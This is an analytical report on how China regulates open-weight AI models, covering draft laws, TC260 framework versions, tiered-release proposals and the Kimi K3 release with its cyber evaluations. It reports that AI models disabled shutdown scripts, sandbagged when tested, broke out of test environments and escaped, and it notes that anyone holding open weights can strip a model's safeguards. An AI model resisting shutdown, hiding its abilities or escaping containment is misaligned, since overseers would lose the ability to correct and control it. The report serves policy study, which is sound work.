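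The draft's requirements for critical AI do not let officials refuse a release in advance. When a provider registers, officials have 30 working days to record it or ask for more material. The draft requires licences only where other laws or administrative regulations already do. Its registration requirement is therefore much less restrictive than the permit in the Model AI Law, although officials have some leverage because they can suspend a company that breaks the rules.

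Article 77 sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose AI, which the draft defines loosely as AI with broad cognitive abilities and uses in several fields. Most frontier chatbots would arguably qualify, whatever their size. Developers would have to ensure safety through "value alignment" (making a system's goals match human values) and other means, assess their systems regularly and report the results.

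### Open and powerful at the same time

Suppose the laboratory in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a model large enough to pass any threshold the drafters might choose.

The Scholars' Draft would probably let even the largest lab in China avoid the rules on critical AI for a model by releasing it as free and open source. Article 95 exempts free and open-source AI from the law, and nothing in Article 50, which defines the critical class, brings powerful models back in. The exemption would therefore remove the most duties from the models that could do the most harm.

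The drafters may not have meant Article 95 to exempt all open-source models from the law. Article 90 makes the provider of a foundation model jointly liable if it knew, or should have known, that someone was using the model illegally and did nothing, but it exempts open-source models from this liability. That exception would be pointless if the law never applied to them. One way to reconcile the two articles is to stress the word "free" in Article 95. A developer that publishes weights but charges large commercial users might not qualify for Article 95's exemption but still benefit from Article 90's. A regulator could use this reading to narrow the Article 95 exemption, but the text does not require it.

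A company's hosted service would still be covered. If the Hangzhou lab also ran a paid chatbot on the same weights, the chatbot would not count as free and open-source AI, and the lab might have to register it and assess it every year. That assessment would in effect test the open model too, but it could come after the upload.

Deleting Article 95 would not fully solve the problem of timing. A new model has no users when it is released, so if scale of use is a necessary test, officials could not class the model as critical until people had adopted it, and by then the weights would be on other people's machines. Officials would also have to decide how to count the users of an open model, whom its developer can't see.

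The Model AI Law treats this case differently. Under version 3.0, the laboratory's model could be both open source and on the negative list. The lab would still need a permit, because Article 83 offers relief from liability but does not waive the permit requirement. With the permit, the lab might face less liability if the model later caused harm. A lab that skipped the permit would also struggle to prove that it ran a proper compliance system.

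The Nanjing draft leaves more to later rules. Its high-risk activities include those with capabilities for "cross-border diffusion" that may trigger systemic risk, according to AI Safety in China. People abroad can download weights from a public website within minutes, so officials could classify the open release of a frontier model as high-risk. They could also read the phrase as covering only what the model does once it is running.

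As *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the EU AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and information on architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, for which the threshold is currently 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier AI law covers even fewer open models, because it starts at 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Chinese legislators could copy the European approach by adding one clause to Article 95, but they would need to choose a compute threshold.

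### Liability under existing law

Until a statute settles who is liable for harm caused by AI, Chinese courts must decide under general law. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on civil disputes over AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the articles apply the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law to deepfakes, voice cloning and false statements by AI systems, and cover the use of a person's image or voice without explicit consent. Mills mentions no exemption or special rule for publishers of open models, and no conditions on release.

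The drafts would considerably change a developer's liability when others misuse its open model. If a fraudster downloads an open model and uses it to clone an actor's voice, the actor may prefer to sue the lab rather than the fraudster, because the lab has money. Under the Scholars' Draft, the lab would not be jointly liable even if it had known about the fraud. Under version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, its liability would depend on its compliance system. Under current law, the actor would need to persuade a court that general rules on fault or defective products apply to a developer that had no contact with the fraudster. The Hangzhou Internet Court's image-model case is of limited help, because the defendant there served end users directly.

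Not all Chinese scholars think open source needs special treatment. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, a 2024 law article on product liability, sees no need for a separate open-source defence. It argues that an AI product need not be a physical object and that courts should sometimes presume that the AI caused the harm. It would also limit the defence that a producer could not have known of a risk, for instance by requiring producers to monitor their products after sale. If courts took this view, open-weight labs could face much the same claims as manufacturers, which might make them more cautious about releasing models even if no official intervened.

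### Whether open models should be exempt

Supporters of an exemption can point to duties that an open-weight developer can't perform. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that broad liability and duties to monitor use place a disproportionate burden on developers who cannot see or control what others do with their models, and so favour closed developers. The Scholars' Draft contains several such duties, requiring providers to warn or suspend users who break the law and to stop illegal output when they find it. A lab that had only published weights would be in breach from the start. Its safest course would be to stop publishing, which would be a strange result for a government that has promoted open release.

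The same paper also warns of the opposite risk, that highly capable and risky models may escape scrutiny if "open source" means only that the weights are public. If the definition also requires public training data, most open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, lose the exemption. The choice of definition may therefore matter more than the exemption itself. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law defines the term, while the Scholars' Draft leaves the definition to whoever enforces the law.

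The argument about control also supports a narrower exemption than the one in Article 95. A lab can't suspend a stranger's copy of its model, but it can assess the risks, test the model and document the results before uploading it. The Scholars' Draft requires a risk assessment before a company provides any AI product, but it exempts open-source developers from that duty as well as from those they can't carry out after release. Article 83 of the Model AI Law is better designed in this respect, because it rewards work a developer can do while it still controls the weights. However, it relies on national standards, which so far include no tests for dangerous abilities.

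In an April 2025 report, Alibaba and a state standards institute suggested relying more on licences. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, they argue that open-source AI may need stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source software, matched to a model's capability and risk. A developer could sue a company that broke such terms, but would struggle to enforce them against anonymous users.

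## The AI Safety Governance Framework and graded management of open models

While the AI law has appeared in some of the State Council's plans and not others, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework is only advisory, but TC260's advice has become binding before. The latest version accurately describes the central problem with open weights: users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. Regulators do not yet require developers to address this problem before publishing a model. Legal scholars have written the most detailed plans for such a requirement, which they call tiered governance.

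### Version 1.0: an early, unnumbered threshold

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* noted the framework's substantial treatment of frontier risks. TC260 warned that AI could find and exploit software flaws, write malicious code, and make it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework also included a scenario in which humans lose control of AI. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, TC260 would not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

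None of these warnings was specific to open models. TC260 pointed out that flaws in a foundation model pass to the models others build on it, but that is true of closed models too. TC260 mainly encouraged open source, partly because sharing technology would strengthen China's supply chain.

Version 1.0 also recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", along with those used in particular industries. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and it is unclear whether model weights offered for download would count as a "system". Even if interpreted broadly, the recommendation would have required registration without creating a general power to refuse a release. Still, official Chinese guidance has included the idea of treating AI differently above a capability threshold since 2024.

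### Version 2.0: open models become a named risk

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025) writes in the state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted this version with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Large companies therefore had a chance to comment on a text that might later constrain them.

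Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the framework's first version to a "declaration" and says the update responded partly to lightweight open-source models, which had lowered the barriers to entry. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify the abuse of open-source models and loss of control as two growing concerns in the new version. The drafters now worried that criminals could turn open models into "malicious models", but they proposed little to prevent it.

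Version 2.0 explained more fully how models could contribute to weapons risks. It said that they learn from broad data that includes basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that they can look up more. Without effective management, extremists might use them to acquire the ability to make such weapons. The loss-of-control scenario also became more specific. According to The Straits Times, TC260 now described a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the trigger, and added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its principles.

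The most lasting change may be a technical one, the grading of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European office that follows Chinese standards, highlights new principles for this grading and measures covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Once officials have agreed on grades, they can attach different duties to each.

Other state-linked documents from the same period expressed less concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. China's official white paper on arms control flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but did not address AI's possible role in biological weapons or cyberattacks. The think tank did find that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards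 against use in cyberattacks, which gave officials test evidence of that risk in addition to a hypothetical scenario.

### Version 3.0: safeguards that nobody can update

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped draft the text. The framework is therefore a good guide to the views of the CAC, China's main AI regulator, even though the CAC did not issue it as a rule.

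TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses open and closed models in the same paragraph, under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms. Users of open models may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and no update can fix all copies. With closed models, the vendor alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit them, and users can't adjust them. It would be hard to derive a ban on open release from this paragraph, since a lab that closed its model would still have weaknesses that the framework lists.

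The cybersecurity section has a new emphasis. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations with instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It adds that defences based on fixed rules may fail, and that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) might start an attack on its own while pursuing a legitimate goal. It does not tie these risks specifically to open models.

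The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote a day before the release that advanced US models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. The two he named, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, are closed. Chinese developers argue that open models help defenders, and a case at Hugging Face supports this argument. The company used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after finding more tightly restricted US models less useful. But The Straits Times also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, so concern about escape applies to Chinese models too.

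Version 3.0 shifts its discussion of loss of control from distant scenarios to recent incidents. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction.

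Biology is less prominent in the official coverage, and Xinhua's notice of the release does not mention it. However, according to the headline of a 10 September brief by AI Safety in China, the CAC had flagged both loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology.

### How version 3.0 grades risk

Version 3.0 of the framework grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. It says regulators and companies should then match their measures to the grade. A system that helps run a power grid would score high for where it is used, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would score high for how widely it is used.

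Grading models by scale of use, place of use and level of intelligence suits services better than open weights. When a lab uploads a model, officials can't yet know how widely or where people will use it. The Scholars' Draft has the same problem with scale of use. Only the level of intelligence can be measured before release, so a workable rule for open models would have to rest mainly on that.

It would also need a cut-off. The principles and the account of inherent risks contain no figure for training compute, parameters or test scores, and official reports on the release mention none. The natural place for one is a three-page appendix on grading, but its title refers only to "principles", and the two other dimensions are hard to reduce to a single number. Any figure there would be advisory. The numbers that could carry legal force are in the draft export list of October 2026.

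The framework has separate guidelines for people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. It has none for publishing weights, so a lab that uploads a model is covered as a developer. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) summarises the general expectation that companies should build safety into every step of design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal, but an open-weight lab controls only design, development and launch.

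The framework could therefore affect open models most through testing before launch. Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped write the framework, told CCTV News that it combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and checks by regulators. The Straits Times reports that, under Chinese standards, outside bodies and security researchers would test and audit open models. Such checks would amount to a discretionary licence only if officials carried them out before release and could reject the results.

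TC260 does not seem eager to go that far. Version 3.0 makes innovation the "first priority" and promotes regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try new technology and make mistakes. Its longest appendix deals with agents, not open models. The framework also counts other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

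### Tiered governance: filing, review or no release

"Tiered governance" (分级管理) means matching controls on a model to its capability or sensitivity. Chinese regulators have used the general idea for years, and the Interim Measures already call for regulation "by type and grade". In 2026, scholars applied the idea in detail to open release.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the clearest version of graded management. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, presented it in May at a roundtable convened by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court. Its three tiers correspond roughly to three steps on the scale of restriction.

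| Open-source technology | Control under Chen's proposal | Nearest step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Regulatory filing | Notification or registration |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | Discretionary licence |
| Core technology bearing on national security | In principle not open; at most, limited opening within a strictly controlled scope | Ban, with narrow exceptions |

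The second row would matter most to Moonshot, DeepSeek and their rivals, since it covers frontier technology by name. These companies currently have nothing to file when they upload a model, but they would need approval for each major one. Chen's three categories do not specify who decides what bears on national security, or by what test, so it is unclear how many models would fall into the third row.

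In research supported by a major state social science fund, the scholar Huang Li proposes a negative list of models whose developers could not publish the weights at all. The list would cover any model whose weights could help someone find system vulnerabilities or work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons.

The second criterion is very broad. Finding vulnerabilities is part of programming well, and defenders need the same skill to fix their systems. Read literally, the list would bar almost every open frontier model and probably many weaker ones. A regulator who adopted Huang's idea would have to specify how serious the vulnerabilities must be and how much help the model must give beyond existing tools. Her weapons criterion is narrower, but it also needs a test that separates textbook chemistry from real help with weapons.

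Some kind of grading has fairly wide support among the scholars closest to AI legislation. Cheung and Wang count Zhou Hui, who led work on the Model AI Law, and Zhang Linghan, who led the rival Scholars' Draft, among its advocates. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the logic of grading to a mass audience.

### Whether Beijing has adopted the idea

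Cheung and Wang first claim that Beijing "is converging" on tiered governance, but they conclude more cautiously that for now legal scholars and official media are discussing the idea and it has not reached legislation. Their conclusion fits the evidence better. A court's roundtable is not a ruling, and a professor who speaks there does not speak for the court. State media often prepare the public for a policy, but they also float ideas that are never adopted.

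President Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai can support either reading. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes his call to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Tiered governance would satisfy both requests, which may be why it appeals to government advisers. Leaving open release alone and monitoring how people use the models would also satisfy both.

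DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, describes it as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, two of the three categories in TC260's framework, which suggests that the framework's vocabulary has reached the top leadership. However, the DigiChina commentary expresses doubt that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about systems with the wrong goals, and Xi set no condition on releasing weights in the speech.

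Beijing also has strong reasons not to restrict open release. At the same court roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall published weights, but also called open weights "digital infrastructure" with implications for sovereignty. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut it off. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for national security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. The engineer's employer benefits from open release, and the argument weakens as hardware improves and developers fit similar abilities into smaller models. Still, officials seem to have accepted a similar argument so far. Webster concludes from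 the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not see an unacceptable risk in any of them.

Official texts support grading AI in general much more clearly than grading permission to publish models. The Ministry of Commerce's reported talks with AI companies are the main sign that officials have considered grading that permission.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

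Any system of tiers needs tests, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has started developing some. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a research centre led by the ministry published a call for companies and experts on 13 July 2026. The centre argued that existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs and that companies needed a standard testing platform to help them comply.

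The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software would feed a model many unusual inputs and stress-test it, and people would oversee the process. The organisers want to reduce false answers, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

The plan lists 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for chatbot filings, also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the centre probably adopted that standard's list, which covers forbidden content, discrimination and other harms.

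Such a test would be a poor basis for tiers of open release because it measures how well a model behaves, whereas Chen's and Huang's proposals depend on what a model can do. A highly capable model that behaves well could pass easily. Jailbreak tests are a little more relevant, but they too measure safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. To sort open models by danger, the centre would have to add tests of skill at hacking or biology, preferably on versions with their refusals removed.

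### From guidance to binding rule: the case of labels

The framework is guidance, not mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), accepted this but called the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Companies therefore have some reason to follow it now, and more reason if they expect it to become binding.

The rules on labelling AI-generated content show how TC260's guidance can harden:

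1. **A duty in outline.** The deep synthesis regulation of 2022 and the Interim Measures of 2023 required labels, but neither explained in technical detail what a label should look like.
2. **Guidance.** In August 2023 TC260 published a practice guide with methods for visible labels, hidden watermarks and file metadata. Companies could ignore it.
3. **A mandatory standard.** In early 2025 the state issued GB 45438-2025, which set out labelling methods in detail. Unlike the filing standard, it is compulsory.
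4. **A rule.** The labelling Measures require providers to follow mandatory national standards. They took effect on the same day as the standard, 1 September 2025.

Two years passed between the labelling guide and the binding requirements. At the same pace, a process for open models that began with version 3.0 could finish in the autumn of 2028, or about a year earlier if it began with version 2.0. But one case can't establish a normal pace, and for labelling, TC260 only had to fill in the details of a legal duty that already existed. No Chinese rule in force when version 3.0 appeared required developers to make a model safe before publishing its weights, so a standard on open release would have had no legal duty to support.

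Warnings also do not always lead to tests. TC260's 2024 guidance for chatbot providers included advice about dangerous abilities and detailed checks for forbidden content. When the state turned the guidance into GB/T 45654-2025, the content checks became tests but the advice did not.

### How far open models have moved along this path

China's AI guidance now covers open models. TC260 named their misuse as a risk in 2025 and noted in 2026 that their safeguards can be removed, and it has principles for grading AI in general. Work on standards has begun in related areas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported in early 2025 that plans for technical standards included frontier risks, and its *AI Safety in China #23* later covered a standard on emergency response to AI incidents. Neither is a test that a model must pass before release.

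Such tests still seem some way off. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC technical centre that helped to draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that regular professional testing was lacking and urgently needed, both to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components and to measure the strength of safeguards. In the same report, Tang Ning, of a cybersecurity industry alliance, said users and security companies could first write standards for their own group, which might later become industry and national standards. These could draw on developers' voluntary policies, such as DeepSeek's and the risk framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI.

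Regulators have moved faster on agents, which companies mostly operate as services. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines under which developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The CAC turned its concern about loss of control into specific instructions for agents before it wrote any for model weights, which suggests that it is paying more attention to agents.

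Even a mandatory standard would not by itself let officials refuse a release, but they could use it to decide whether to grant an export licence. Chen Bing's middle tier relies on this combination of standard and licence.

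## The government's talks with AI companies and the release of Kimi K3

In June 2026, Chinese officials discussed with leading AI companies whether to cut off foreign access to the companies' best models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July, reprinted by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 July, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and on 27 July it put the weights online. There is no public sign that any official tried to stop the release. On thin evidence, some observers took the talks to mean that China's era of open releases was ending, while others took the release and a speech by Xi Jinping to mean that it would continue.

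### Tighter control of people and money

Beijing had been tightening its control over AI expertise for months before the talks. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China. In late May Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Broad new rules on overseas deals followed in early June. Officials had also told the start-ups Moonshot and StepFun to get approval before accepting US capital, according to Quartz (2026).

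None of these measures applied to published weights. A DeepSeek engineer might therefore have needed permission to travel abroad, even though anyone there could download the model she had worked on. But the weights don't reveal the failed experiments or the skill that went into a model, and a government might well care more about keeping that knowledge in the country than about the weights.

The United States had shown how abruptly a government can cut off foreign users. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. By early July Fable was back with new safeguards, but only some "trusted" US organisations could use Mythos. The shutdown gave Chinese labs an opening. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source,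 but not all* notes that Z.ai released a large open model one day after Anthropic cut international access to Fable.

It is unclear how much the US order influenced the Chinese talks. Reuters presents the two as parallel, with both governments now treating advanced AI as a national asset. Two Reuters sources described a different concern, that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. That is a good reason to build better defences, or to build a Chinese Mythos, as Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, has urged, but a less obvious reason to keep Chinese models from foreigners. The order is also a poor precedent for open models, since Anthropic could comply only because it had the weights on its own servers.

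### What Reuters learned, and from how many people

The report relies on people who were not authorised to speak to the press. All of them described the meetings, but fewer described the details:

| Reported point | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Officials met top technology companies over the previous month about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
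| The limits under discussion covered closed models and more open ones | Two |
| The scope was undecided, and limits might apply only to future models | Two |
| Leaking or stealing proprietary AI technology could become an offence under the national security law | One |
| New measures could restrict who funds Chinese AI start-ups | One, the same person |

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. None of the five answered Reuters' questions, so no one who took part has confirmed or denied the account. Announcement No. 48, the export proposal that followed in October, makes the account more credible.

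Reuters does not mention the CAC, which regulates chatbots. If MOFCOM was in charge, officials were treating the best models more as a trade and security issue than a content issue. That fits the powers MOFCOM already has through the export catalogue.

Reuters could not find out how a restriction would work, and it was unclear when one would take effect, if ever. ByteDance could block foreign accounts from a hosted model and still serve Chinese customers, but overseas access to a public download can't be blocked this way. Even if a Chinese repository checked users' identity cards before letting them download the file, one user could copy it to a foreign site. Limiting overseas access to an open model would therefore mean not publishing the weights, or giving them privately to vetted Chinese customers.

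The motive is also unclear. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from worry about AI systems with the wrong goals or about technology leaks. The rest of the reported agenda favours the second explanation. Penalties for theft and limits on investors would do little to stop a criminal from misusing a model, but would help keep know-how in China.

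The OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), a later summary dated 21 July, adds chip technology and important training data to the list of things officials might control. It is a software-written entry in a database of AI incidents, so it is weak evidence for anything Reuters did not report. If the wider list is accurate, it would again suggest concern about leakage.

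### Two versions of the roundtable proposal

Reuters looked for hints about how restrictions might work in the graded controls that legal scholars had discussed at the Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. It drew this connection itself and did not report any source as saying that MOFCOM was working from the scholars' scheme.

The two published accounts of the proposal also differ on who made it and how it would treat frontier models. Reuters attributes it to "participants" and says the top tier would cover "the most sensitive frontier models", which the state would bar from public release or restrict to domestic use. Cheung and Wang attribute it to Chen Bing alone and place frontier technology in the middle tier. Under their version, a developer could still publish a model like Kimi K3 with official approval, whereas under Reuters' version officials might forbid publication altogether.

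According to a Xinhua commentary of 19 July, the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month also calls for exploring "classified and graded management" (分类分级管理) of AI as a whole, not of model weights specifically.

Alibaba was one of the companies at the talks. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on its Qwen models, has since publicly criticized grading. At an internet conference in Wuzhen on 3 November, he discussed a scheme that would sort models into three classes by ability and restrict access to the strongest. *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (贾, 2026) reports that Liu accepted that open models carry extra risks, but objected that people may be underestimating what today's models can do. He argued that better training methods could unlock hidden abilities in existing weights years from now. He preferred to look for solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry norms.

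Liu is probably right about the measurement problem, but that problem doesn't clearly support his conclusion. If officials tend to underestimate models, they have a reason to set the threshold lower, because publication can't be undone. His argument works better against a scheme that tests a model once and treats its classification as final.

### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The model ranked first on a front-end coding leaderboard where developers compare results without knowing which model produced them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

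Xi opened the World AI Conference the next day. In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he calls on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". This line, from the first of his four points, on innovation and growth, drew the most attention. He does not mention weights or frontier models, and he makes no promise about what Chinese companies will publish.

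The Chinese wording is broader than the English suggests. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from an Australian security think tank, traces the slogan "open source and openness" (开源开放) to the 2017 AI development plan, where it seems to cover any sharing of research or technology that could help Chinese AI. In March 2026 Xinhua applied the slogan to chip architecture. So Beijing could close its most powerful models, leave the smaller ones open, and still say it was following Xi's line.

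His second point is about keeping AI "secure and controllable". He asks for laws, monitoring and emergency measures to keep AI "always under human control". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with open weights, which nobody can monitor or shut down once they are public. But he may not mean "control" literally, since Arcesati notes that the word can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology in Chinese AI policy.

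In the same passage, Xi urges countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He was presumably thinking of Washington, but if Reuters is right, his own commerce ministry had just spent a month discussing limits on foreign access for reasons of national security. His words don't bind the ministry, but they would make a sweeping restriction more embarrassing. So would the rest of the speech, which offers developing countries 5,000 training places and a series of AI cooperation centres. Cheung and Wang think access to models is the main thing that China's new World AI Cooperation Organization can offer its members.

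Near the end, Xi says that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese text, given in Xinhua's commentary, he says that regulators should both judge more precisely how much to regulate and improve safeguards against loss of control in good time. The commentary adds that the aim is not to shackle AI development. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful" shift, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the bottom of such speeches. She adds that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

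Webster thinks this echoes a formula Xi has used since 2014, in which development and security depend on each other and the state insists on both. On this reading, which seems the best one, Xi had not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

### When the weights appeared, and on what terms

Moonshot released the weights as promised. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records them on Hugging Face on 27 July, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives the same date. The upload was on time, since the US and British government testers who examined the model had noted a deadline of 27 July, though Cheung and Wang say it came a day early. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, little more than half a byte per parameter, which makes the model easier to store than its parameter count suggests.

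Along with the weights, Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of the infrastructure it had used in training. Foreign competitors could therefore learn something about how Moonshot had built the model, which is the kind of knowledge that the travel and investment rules seem designed to protect.

K3's licence is stricter than that of Kimi K2, the 2025 model. K2 had an MIT licence with one added condition, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Lv describes this as a modified MIT licence too, but Willison, who quotes the text, says that the licence no longer uses that name. Willison gives Moonshot credit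 for calling the model "open weight" and not "open source".

This clause protects Moonshot's income. It sets no condition based on nationality, so it would not help a government keep the model from foreigners. OpenRouter soon offered K3 from seven providers, most at about Moonshot's own price.

Alibaba's behaviour that month may be more informative than Moonshot's, because Reuters reports that Alibaba took part in the talks and doesn't mention Moonshot. On 19 July Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open, although it had kept Qwen 3.7 closed. According to Webster, it resumed publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that host them. Alibaba probably wouldn't have announced this if it expected an imminent ban, unless it wanted to publish the weights before the ban took effect.

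### How dangerous Kimi K3 was

Four days before the upload, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The joint evaluation found K3 better at hacking than any earlier open model they had tested, but well below the best US models.

The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model for cyber work in June. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

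The second test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The testers estimate that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial network access.

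The tests behind these figures had several limitations. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and deliberately included a route for the attacker. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the testers to a few evaluations, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the US models with external safeguards switched off, to measure maximum ability, whereas the public gets versions that refuse more.

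K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The company could fix this in a hosted model. The failure matters less in an open-weight model, where the main concern is the model's underlying capability.

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in cyber ability. According to ASPI, a study published on 17 July by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks. In 2025 open models had trailed by six to ten months. On simulated network attacks the lag was still about seven months. AISI planned to test K3 in the same way once the weights were public. It reported in August that K3 had got around a test environment, too late to influence any decision about the upload.

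### What the release reveals about Beijing's position

Officials had eleven days between K3's announcement and its upload, and they could hardly have missed one of the most discussed models in the world. They also had ways to stop the release, if only a telephone call to the company, which already needed their approval to take US money. This supports Webster's view that Beijing saw no unacceptable risk in K3.

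This is probably right, but it assumes somebody made a decision. MOFCOM may not have finished working out its policy. To stop K3 without a published rule, an official would have had to make Moonshot break a public promise ten days after Xi had praised open source in front of foreign delegations. Even an official with serious doubts might have allowed the release and waited to object to the next model.

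It is also possible that officials examined K3 privately and approved it. DigiChina describes the launch as "seemingly coordinated" with the conference, which would imply some contact beforehand. No source reports an approval, but events in July would have looked the same to the public if there had been one. In that case, China already had an informal version of a discretionary licence.

Webster may well be right that commercial motives best explain why Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. But a list of published models can't show how many other releases officials discouraged.

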